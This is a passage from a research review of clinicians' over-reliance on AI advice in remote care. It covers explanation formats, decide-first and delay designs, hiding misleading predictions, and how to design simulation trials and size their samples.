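Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those shown a single diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

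The study's figures give little support to that explanation. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time, whether or not they saw step-by-step reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained a mistake, they agreed with it 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps closely, the mistakes should have made them agree less often.

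Some of the advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. Radiologists followed right advice about nine times in ten, so the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still did better than the single-diagnosis group in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

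The result for the list of diagnoses is more worrying. When the first diagnosis and its justification were wrong, 80 per cent of the radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis, even though a list sounds like a good way to get doctors to consider several possibilities, as they are taught to, before settling on one.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. In one of their cases, for example, a woman had an eye tumour and signs of cancer in her liver and spine, and the right diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. The list had metastatic carcinoma at the top and did not include melanoma. The step-by-step version reached the right diagnosis.

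The same case also suggests treating the 80 per cent figure with caution. The researchers counted only fully correct answers as right, but "metastatic cancer" is close to the truth, and a radiologist might well have written it without any help. The researchers also did not ask for a judgement before showing the AI's advice, so the figure is not a strict over-reliance rate. Finally, the list was wrong in different cases from the other formats, and those cases may have been harder.

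A shorter list might keep most of the benefit, because the third, fourth and fifth items were never right. The right diagnosis was first in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three, and missing from the list in four. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their opinions would not have revealed any of this.

### Does an explanation help if it makes the answer easier to check?

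*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer, which could explain these mixed results. On this view, step-by-step reasoning helps because a doctor can check each step against the patient's scan and history. A heat map doesn't help because it shows only which parts of the scan influenced the AI's answer, not whether the answer was right.

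The idea fits the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues well, but it fits the radiologist study only partly. As the idea predicts, step-by-step reasoning was associated with better diagnoses. But the idea also predicts that radiologists would reject more wrong advice when they could check the reasoning, and they did not. It also doesn't easily explain the results for the list, which gave radiologists plenty to check because it included a reason for each diagnosis. The idea could still hold if the radiologists compared the five items with one another instead of with the scan, but nobody measured this.

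*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly, using cited passages, which are among the easiest explanations for a doctor to check. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians received 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

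The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. For questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise.

The trouble came when a source seemed to support a wrong answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
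| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The strict over-reliance rate was therefore 65 per cent with apparent support and 8 per cent without it. Physicians were also worse at telling right advice from wrong when a source seemed to support the advice (d′ of 0.35, compared with 0.99). Apparent support mostly made them more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

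These figures don't prove that the sources made the physicians change their minds. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, even though Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from whether the answer was right. The physician was right and the AI wrong in only 48 decisions, and no group saw the AI's answers without sources. The physicians also had to rate every source, whereas a doctor with a full inbox might not open any.

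Still, the study suggests that "easier to check" is too vague. A citation lets a doctor check whether the AI has reported a guideline accurately, but not whether the guideline applies to this patient. If a drafted reply recommends stretches for a sore calf and cites sound advice on muscle strain, the source supports the draft, but the patient may still have a blood clot. The doctor needs evidence that could show the diagnosis is wrong, such as the patient's remark about swelling. An explanation that gives only evidence for the AI's answer adds reading without making an error much easier to find.

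Even good evidence doesn't help someone who can't interpret it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of skin diagnoses in experiments with 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. The formats were a diagnosis with a confidence score alone, similar images, heat maps and text from an LLM (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). Lead author Orson Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner (MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Family doctors who assess photographs remotely may fall in between, knowing enough to follow an explanation about the border of a mole but perhaps not enough to see that it is wrong.

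### Cues for messages, photographs and video calls

The suggestions that follow are inferences from these experiments, since none of them compared cues in remote care.

For drafted replies to patient messages, a single confidence light for the whole draft would probably help little. Physicians in Biro's study often edited faulty drafts but left the error in place, so a clinician who sees a red light might rewrite the wrong sentence and feel reassured. It would be more useful to mark the doubtful sentence and show the patient's own words beside it. This would still miss what the draft leaves out, so the software could also list important questions that neither the patient's message nor the record answers, such as whether a sore calf is also swollen. A clinician can check that list against the message in a few seconds, and a false alarm leads to little more than one extra question to the patient.

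For photographs, a confidence score seems a better fit, because the AI usually gives one short answer and the clinician can look at the image again. The score should come with a suggested response to a low value, such as asking for a sharper picture or sending the case to a dermatologist. If the software offers alternatives, the radiologist study supports showing two rather than five, with a reminder that the right diagnosis may not be among them. It might also help to name a visible feature that would count against the AI's answer. Designers should test the layout as well as the content, because the order of the buttons changed physicians' diagnoses in the experiment by Groh and colleagues.

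Clinicians have little time to read during a video call, whereas the radiologists had no time limit. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, far too many to take in while a patient is talking. A short prompt to ask or look for something, such as "Ask whether the pain comes on with exercise", would suit a call better than a colour or an argument, because the patient is there to answer. But each false prompt interrupts the conversation, so a service should probably keep prompts for problems that would be dangerous to miss and show the longer explanation after the call.

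## Does it help to change when, or whether, the advice appears?

Making people think before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance, but the best evidence comes from members of the public choosing ingredients for meals, and their overall accuracy did not improve. In a trial with physicians, those who decided first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Hiding advice that is likely to mislead can lead to undertreatment, as hospital clinicians who knew that an AI had withheld its opinion missed more of the treatments their patients needed than they had without AI. The clinical experiments used written cases or scans, so applying their results to telemedicine assumes that clinicians respond similarly to messages and calls.

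### Ways to make people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with AI advice on 199 American adults recruited online.

For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

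Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Others used one of these designs:

- **Decide first:** they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Delay:** a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **On request:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

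| | No AI | Advice straight away | Decide first, delay or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

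Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, which suggests that people also lost some good advice. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would alone have raised it by nearly five points. Accuracy when the AI was right must therefore have fallen by about five points, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this smaller loss cancelled most of the gain.

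The trade-off would be worse with a more accurate AI. If the same two changes occurred in a clinic whose AI was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, overall accuracy would fall by almost four percentage points. Clinicians might miss out on good advice less often than these participants did, because they know more about medicine than most people know about carbohydrates.

### Who benefited, and who liked it

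Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a higher and a lower half. In the higher half, the forcing designs reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent. In the lower half, the share fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the designs mostly helped people who like to think hard, and could therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else.

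The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of right answers about which ingredient to remove by 21 percentage points in the higher half and 17 in the lower half, and both gains were statistically significant. The gap was wider on the complete task, which also required choosing the best replacement and where the gains were nine and three points from very low baselines. A significant result in only one group doesn't by itself show that the groups differ.

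Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). People with a high need for cognition also trusted the forcing designs less and were less keen to use them, although they gained at least as much from them as other participants. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worst with the systems they trusted and liked most. A telemedicine company that chose between designs by surveying its clinicians could easily pick the one that produces the most over-reliance.

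### Deciding first in a trial with physicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians took part online and worked on written cases, without seeing patients. Twenty-seven could use an adapted version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the AI, which gave its own assessment and listed where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

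Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85 per cent, and those who decided first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. Both groups scored higher than the 75 per cent that the physicians who decided first had scored before consulting the AI.

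This doesn't mean that the AI-first order is safer. The AI alone scored 87 per cent in the main results, so physicians generally gained by moving towards its answers. The researchers did not seed any errors, and in a trial without seeded errors, physicians tend to score higher with whichever order makes them follow the AI more. Such a trial can't show which order would have protected them when the AI was badly wrong.

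Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, on cases that took more than ten minutes. That difference could be due to chance, but excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised it to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. A remote clinician might accept an extra minute for a difficult diagnosis but not for each of 60 messages.

Other experiments show that clinicians can still over-rely on AI advice after deciding first. The general practitioners in Micocci's study and the dermatology physicians in Chanda's all answered before they saw the AI's advice, but still abandoned many of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have reduced over-reliance somewhat.

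Nobody appears to have run a clinical trial of a forced delay or of advice on request. The Lahore trials offer some hints about advice on request, because physicians had to choose to open the AI's recommendation. In the first trial, physicians whose AI recommendations were wrong still scored much lower than those whose recommendations were right. Making advice available only on request can't protect clinicians who request it every time, and those who request it only when unsure will see it mainly when they are least able to judge it.

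A delay might suit some forms of remote care better than others. On a video call, the clinician can listen to the patient during a 30-second delay, so it need not waste time. A dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest has no time to wait. For messages and photographs, the delay is useful only if the clinician spends it looking at the case. A clinician who has learned how long it lasts may open another message instead.

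### The risk of clinging to a first answer

Having doctors make a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. A doctor who has already written "eczema" under a photograph may read the AI's suggestion of a fungal infection mainly to find reasons why it is wrong.

The evidence on whether physicians do this is hard to interpret. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) asked five junior hormone specialists to diagnose difficult cases alone and again after reading an AI's opinion. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI's, the share they corrected ranged from 35.4 to 47.2 per cent.

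The specialists may have accepted nearly all the good advice available, even though they corrected only 47 per cent of their mistakes. The AI was right in only 47 of the 82 cases. If it was right in about half of the cases that a specialist got wrong, then accepting all of its correct advice would have fixed only about half of those mistakes. The specialists also sometimes replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI.

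The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were willing to change their minds too. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of those who decided first never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required steps, but all of them changed something in their answers. They might still have changed more if they had not committed to an answer first, which would fit the better results in the AI-first group.

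The clinician's answer can also bias the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering what the physician had written, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If a physician pastes in "strained calf" and the AI agrees, the physician may take this as independent confirmation when it partly repeats what they wrote.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also finds that a clinician's input can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. It gives instructions for a workflow in which the AI completes its own analysis before the clinician shares theirs. A remote service could go further by having the software store the AI's opinion before the clinician types anything, then reveal it after the clinician has decided. This would prevent the AI from repeating the clinician's view and the clinician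 from seeing the AI's opinion too early.

### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

The other approach is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its advice in some cases. K Health's clinic already uses it for some possible emergencies. Much of the research on the method assumes that clinicians who get no advice decide as they would if the AI did not exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. The researchers prepared 45 written cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe well enough. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

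Three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. Clinicians therefore had to decide separately whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning it was likely.

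Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI score. The other 134 used a version that hid the scores likely to mislead and showed "the model defers to you" instead. Three of the six patients had at least one such score. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that they could not infer from a hidden score whether the patient had the condition.

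The main results cover only the decisions for which the AI's score was likely to mislead:

| | No AI | Inaccurate scores shown | Those scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The second row is the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it, and the third is the share of patients with a condition who were not. Hiding the inaccurate scores removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

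The size of the recovery in accuracy is uncertain. The researchers compared each version of the AI with no AI, but did not test whether 55 per cent was significantly better than 50. The remaining gap between 55 and 62 per cent could also be due to chance. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparisons with no AI, including the statistically significant increase in missed treatments.

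### Why "the model defers to you" is not the same as no AI

Clinicians with hidden scores still saw the AI's other scores for the same patient. Suppose a patient is breathless from both pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI gives pneumonia a high score but wrongly gives heart failure a low one. If the software hides only the low score, the clinician sees a high score for pneumonia and a blank next to heart failure. The clinician may prescribe antibiotics and not look for a second cause. Without AI, pneumonia would not have been more prominent than heart failure.

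Jabbour and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Another is that clinicians took the AI's silence to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that silence did not mean this. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, which suggests that the message affected how they saw the patient.

Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, on a conservation task, in which withholding advice did reduce the harm from an inaccurate AI. Participants saw either all of the AI's advice on a case or none of it. In telemedicine, hiding an entire drafted reply might be safer than removing one doubtful sentence, because the remaining sentences could make the reply look complete.

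Experience with decision-support tools may help when the AI defers. Clinicians who had never used such tools missed 30 per cent of needed treatments without AI and 43 per cent when the AI deferred, compared with 35 and 37 per cent among those who had. But only 78 clinicians had used them. These clinicians were more often physicians and tended to be older, and the researchers did not test whether the groups differed significantly.

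Clinicians might also apply what they learned from earlier advice when the AI gives none. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their earlier experiment, in which participants classified images for a simulated medical diagnosis. Those who had worked with a biased AI kept repeating its mistakes when they worked alone. Warnings reduced this effect in the 2026 experiments, but in the last one, participants with AI support still made more errors than those who had never had it. A clinician who has read hundreds of AI drafts that treat calf pain as a strain might also treat it as a strain when the software withholds the next draft.

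### How would a clinic know what to hide?

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They hid all of the roughly 25 wrong scores and a few right ones, about 11 per cent of the total, to make the selection less perfect. This was a sensible way to study how clinicians react to hidden advice, but a clinic couldn't do it because it wouldn't know in advance which scores were wrong. Real software would hide more right scores and leave some wrong ones on the screen, so its results would probably be worse.

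Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, developed a rule that a clinic could apply. Forty clinicians, working with and without AI, looked for tears on scans of 200 anterior cruciate ligaments, which stabilise the knee. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the remaining mistakes.

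The researchers then built a statistical model of when the AI was likely to correct a clinician and when it was likely to mislead one. They found a range of AI outputs in which misleading advice was more likely, and proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis within that range. They estimated this would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent.

The benefit is smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. In 1,000 readings, clinicians would make about 128 mistakes without AI and 36 with it. About 16 of the 36 would involve automation bias, and hiding the risky advice would prevent roughly seven of those. But it could also hide advice that would have corrected other mistakes. Because this AI corrected far more errors than it caused, hiding too much of its advice would quickly do more harm than good.

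The 41.7 per cent is also a calculation. The clinicians never used a version that withheld its advice, so the estimate doesn't show how they would respond to one. If they reacted like the hospital clinicians in the later experiment, some of the benefit would disappear. But the knee task had a single question with a single answer, which makes it more like the conservation experiment, so the loss might be smaller.

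A second AI could also choose which of the main AI's predictions to hide. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with hospital data on outcomes such as death and readmission. When the main AI was better than the simulated clinicians, hiding its least reliable predictions improved their combined performance without making it less fair to some groups of patients. When the clinicians were better, relying on them alone was often as fair or fairer. These simulations also involved no real clinicians, so they can't show how clinicians would respond to hidden predictions.

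### A worked example: a queue of drafted replies

This example applies these workflows to a remote clinician who answers 50 patient messages a day, or about 1,000 a month, using replies drafted by an LLM. All the numbers are assumptions, although a few are based on the experiments.

- Sixty drafts contain an error that matters. With drafts shown straight away, the clinician sends 40 of them uncorrected, about the same proportion as in Biro's simulation.
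- Another 100 drafts make an important point that the clinician would have missed alone, such as a question about a swollen leg. She keeps 90 of these points and deletes ten.
- Writing a reply without a draft takes a minute longer. She then makes a serious mistake in 20 per cent of the messages that had a faulty draft, and misses every one of the important points.
- Deciding first means typing a short judgement, such as "needs a visit today", before the draft appears. It takes 20 seconds and reduces the number of faulty replies she sends by a quarter, in line with the fall from 64 to 48 per cent in the meal experiment. It also makes her reject ten more of the 100 good points.

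| Workflow | Extra time in the month | Faulty replies sent | Good points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft shown straight away | None | 40 | 10 |
| Decide first, every message | 5 h 33 min | 30 | 20 |
| 30-second delay, every message | 2 h 47 min to 8 h 20 min | 30 | 20 |
| Draft on request, opened half the time | 8 h 20 min | 26 | 55 |
| Doubtful drafts hidden | 2 h 4 min | 28 | 19 |
| Decide first, 100 worrying messages only | 33 min | 36 | 11 |

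If the clinician decides on every message before seeing the draft, she avoids ten faulty replies but misses ten good points. Whether that helps patients depends on whether the faulty replies would do more harm than missing the good points. She also spends about 33 extra minutes for each faulty reply she avoids. In practice, she might start typing "routine" without thinking to reach the draft, which would reduce the benefit but leave most of the extra time.

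The delay has the same assumed effect, because the meal experiment found no significant difference between the designs. How much time it adds depends on what the clinician does while waiting. A 30-second delay adds only ten seconds if she spends 20 of them on reading the message that she would have done anyway, but all 30 if she waits first and reads afterwards.

Drafts on request lead to the fewest faulty replies in this example, but mainly because the clinician reads fewer drafts. She opens 30 of the 60 faulty ones and sends 20 of those uncorrected, and she makes six mistakes of her own in the other 30 messages. She also never sees half of the good points. Drafts on request might suit a service whose drafts rarely add to what its clinicians know, but they would be a poor choice for one whose drafts often include points its clinicians would miss.

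For the hidden drafts, the example assumes that the software hides half of the 60 faulty ones and a tenth of the 940 sound ones. That makes 124 hidden drafts, about three-quarters of them sound. If the clinician answered the 30 messages with hidden faulty drafts as she would without AI, she would get six wrong. The table shows eight because it scales this number up by the increase in missed treatments when the hospital AI deferred. The other 30 faulty drafts stay on the screen, and she still sends 20 of them.

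The option that takes the least time is to ask clinicians for a first judgement only on worrying messages. The example assumes that 100 messages mention symptoms such as chest pain or sudden swelling, and that 24 of the 60 faulty drafts are replies to them. Deciding first on these messages would then take 33 minutes and prevent four faulty replies, or about eight minutes per faulty reply prevented. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggested using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The software should select these messages from the patient's own words, because an AI that has misclassified a message as routine would leave it out.

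If the AI were better and only ten drafts in 1,000 were faulty, having clinicians decide on every message before seeing the draft would prevent fewer than two faulty replies a month. It would still take more than five hours and lose ten good points.

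## How should an intervention be tested in a remote clinic?

A remote clinic should do most of its testing in simulations, where mistakes can't reach patients, and then check that the benefit holds in live care. Simulations also need fewer consultations, because researchers can decide how much wrong advice clinicians see. In live care they have to wait for the AI to make mistakes, and if it is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, even a modest trial needs about 4,800 consultations in each group.

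Such tests seem to be rare, although regulators depend heavily on clinicians to catch AI errors. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before anyone uses it. This relies on what the article calls a fragile assumption, that clinicians can reliably correct a complex system while caring for patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5 per cent of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials.

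### What each kind of study can establish

| Study | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who joins the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of existing work | How long clinicians spend on a case, what they check and where they go wrong now | Whether any change would help | Human factors specialist, clinicians who do the work, patients |
| Vignette experiment | Whether the intervention changes decisions when the right answer is known | Whether it works in a busy inbox | Psychologist, statistician, clinical experts who set the right answers |
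| Simulation with actors and a realistic record system | Whether it works when clinicians have to search, ask questions and manage a queue | Whether the effect lasts and patients benefit | Interface designer, software engineers, privacy staff |
| Silent running beside live care | How often the AI is wrong about this clinic's patients, and in what way | How clinicians respond to its advice | AI researchers, data engineers |
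| Randomised live trial | Whether the intervention improves decisions in ordinary work | Why it worked or failed, unless earlier studies explain it | Trial manager, independent safety board |

Observation can rule out a bad idea with little effort. If clinicians open the patient's record for only a third of messages, a prompt to "check the record" would add a lot of work, and most of them will probably learn to dismiss it. Observers can also find workarounds that don't show up in software logs, such as pasting the same safe phrase into every reply.

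Vignettes are good for choosing between versions of an intervention because a researcher can test several versions in a few weeks. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that the most important feature of an evaluation is whether people have to respond to the tool. A confidence cue that identifies 80 per cent of errors in a computer test may still not help clinicians, so even a short experiment with clinicians is more useful than another measurement of accuracy.

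In telephone and video care, the clinician's main advantage is the chance to ask another question, which written cases don't allow. Actors playing patients can answer such questions, as they did for Vedadi and colleagues. A test of over-reliance on AI intake should give the actor facts that the AI never asked about. For example, the man with the burning chest would mention the stairs only if the clinician asked what brings the pain on.

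In silent running, the AI produces advice on live cases but nobody involved in the care sees it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation, used this method and reports that it eliminated the risk of automation bias. Silent running can't measure automation bias, because clinicians never see the advice.

A silent trial can still show how much over-reliance is possible. The clinician replies without seeing the AI's draft, so experts can compare the two and count the cases where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong. To estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within one percentage point, they would need to check about 1,800 drafts. Many silent trials do not make this comparison. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly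 all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was clinically true of the patients, and the review found relatively little about how people would use the tool.

A clinic doesn't have to follow the table's order strictly. Silent running should start early because it supplies real AI errors for the simulation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends stress tests with unusual inputs before the AI affects care. For patient messages, one such input might be a daughter's message about her mother.

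*The silent trial* recommends having a clinical expert who champions the project, secures funding and argues for the tool's adoption. The paper is probably right that projects stall without such a person. But the champion shouldn't decide which drafts were wrong or whether a trial should stop, since either decision could prevent the tool from being adopted.

### A test system for messages

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial from Johns Hopkins University, shows what a simulation platform for messages might look like. The researchers loaded 6,941 requests for medical advice from 497 older patients into a system inside the university's firewall, separate from the live medical records. Users can rebuild a conversation between a patient and a clinician and compare it with a version that includes suggestions from GPT-4.1, which can sort messages, flag urgent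 ones and draft replies.

The researchers estimate that the system costs at most 4.4 cents per message to run, so processing the whole collection would cost about $300. Clinicians' time would be by far the largest expense in any trial that used the system.

The tutorial also shows how privacy measures can spoil a test. The software that removes names and other identifiers also removed some medicine names by mistake. A clinician can't notice that a draft recommends the wrong medicine if the medicine's name is missing from the patient's message. The software also missed about 5 per cent of identifiers, so the researchers kept treating every message as confidential. For a trial with a few hundred messages, staff could check each one by hand.

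Physicians and others who tried the system asked for more information about the patient. This information is very important in a study of over-reliance, because without a record clinicians have little to check the draft against. The researchers tested whether the system worked but didn't measure how well clinicians performed on it. To measure clinicians' performance, a clinic would need to add a mock patient record and a log of what each clinician opens, changes and sends.

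### A model trial

Suppose a clinic has built the kind of cue suggested earlier for drafted replies, which marks doubtful sentences and lists unasked questions. It recruits 180 clinicians who answer patients' messages as part of their work and randomly assigns 60 to each of three arms, or groups:

- **No AI:** clinicians see the message and the record, and write the reply themselves.
- **AI alone:** they also see a drafted reply.
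- **AI with the cue:** they see the same draft with the cue added.

The results are hard to interpret without an arm in which clinicians work without AI, though this arm is easy to cut when money is short. Suppose clinicians with AI but no cue send 40 per cent of the wrong drafts uncorrected, and clinicians without AI make the same mistakes in 25 per cent of those cases. A cue that brings the rate down to 25 per cent has then removed all the harm from the wrong advice, but without the arm, the remaining 25 per cent would look like a failure of the cue. The arm also lets researchers avoid asking clinicians for a judgement before they see the draft, since asking could change how they respond to it.

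Each clinician answers 40 messages, and four of the drafts are wrong. This 10 per cent error rate is a compromise between realism and the number of messages each clinician has to answer. If half the drafts were wrong, clinicians would soon suspect all of them. At a more realistic 5 per cent, each would have to answer 80 messages to see four wrong drafts.

The wrong drafts come from a pool of 40, so that the result doesn't depend on four particular mistakes. Half are natural errors that experts found during silent running, and half are seeded. Natural errors are mistakes the AI actually makes, but some may be impossible to detect from the message and record. With seeded errors, researchers can make sure that clinicians have the evidence to detect them and that the pool includes false reassurance, false alarms and missing questions. Every wrong draft has a corrected version, which other clinicians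 see with the same message, to separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case.

Seeded errors can look fake. Airport security has long had the same problem, because some X-ray systems insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognised some of the images as artificial and found others unrealistic, since no terrorist would put a weapon where it was so easy to find. Before the trial, the clinic could show its drafts to a few clinicians who aren't taking part and ask them to pick out the seeded ones. If they do better than chance, the drafts need rewriting.

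The cue has to come from the software the clinic would use. If researchers place warnings next to the errors by hand, they are testing a perfect cue. They should also report natural and seeded errors separately, since the cue may catch seeded ones more easily.

Two experts score each reply without knowing which arm it came from, and a third settles disagreements. The experts use a checklist written before the trial, with items such as "asks about swelling" or "tells the patient to be seen today". AI drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' replies, so the experts may still guess the arm. The researchers should ask the experts to guess at the end and report how often the guesses were right.

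| Outcome | In the simulation | In a later live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong drafts whose error remains in the reply | The same, for consultations that experts review |
| Under-reliance | Share of sound drafts after which the reply still contains a serious error | The same |
| Time | Minutes from opening a message to sending the reply | The same, leaving out idle periods |
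| Workload | Questionnaire after the session | Monthly questionnaire, and messages left until the next day |
| Patient harm | Experts' rating of what each faulty reply would probably have led to | Emergency visits, admissions and late diagnoses within 30 days |

Both error measures are broader than the strict ones, but the arm without AI shows roughly how many of the errors would have happened anyway.

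Participants should know that AI drafts can be wrong, as they would at work, but not that four of the drafts contain errors or that the study is about catching them, because otherwise they will hunt for mistakes. The researchers would explain the full purpose afterwards and let anyone withdraw their data.

### How many clinicians does it need?

The calculation starts with the size of the effect that the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose it is a fall in accepted wrong advice from 40 to 25 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of that size (80 per cent power), and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if the cue does nothing. If every decision were independent, the number of wrong-advice decisions in each arm would be:

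n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 150

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

Decisions by the same clinician aren't independent, because a clinician who is careless in one decision is more likely to be careless in others. With four decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the researchers have to multiply the sample size calculated for independent decisions by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. They therefore need about 240 decisions from 60 clinicians in each arm.

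Giving each clinician more wrong drafts reduces the number of clinicians, but only up to a point:

| Wrong drafts per clinician | Decisions needed per arm | Clinicians needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 240 | 60 |
| 10 | 420 | 42 |
| 20 | 720 | 36 |

With a correlation of 0.2, no number of drafts can bring the requirement below 30 clinicians.

The Lahore trials were smaller than this. The AEA RCT Registry lists a plan for 25 physicians per arm in the first trial, enough to detect an eight-point difference in the average score. The plan made no allowance for correlated decisions, which was reasonable because each physician contributed a single average. But an average over right and wrong advice can't replace a separate measure of over-reliance. In the nudge trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians each received three wrong recommendations. If the two arms were equal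 in size, the calculation above suggests that the trial could reliably detect only a fall as large as 40 to about 20 per cent in the share of wrong recommendations accepted.

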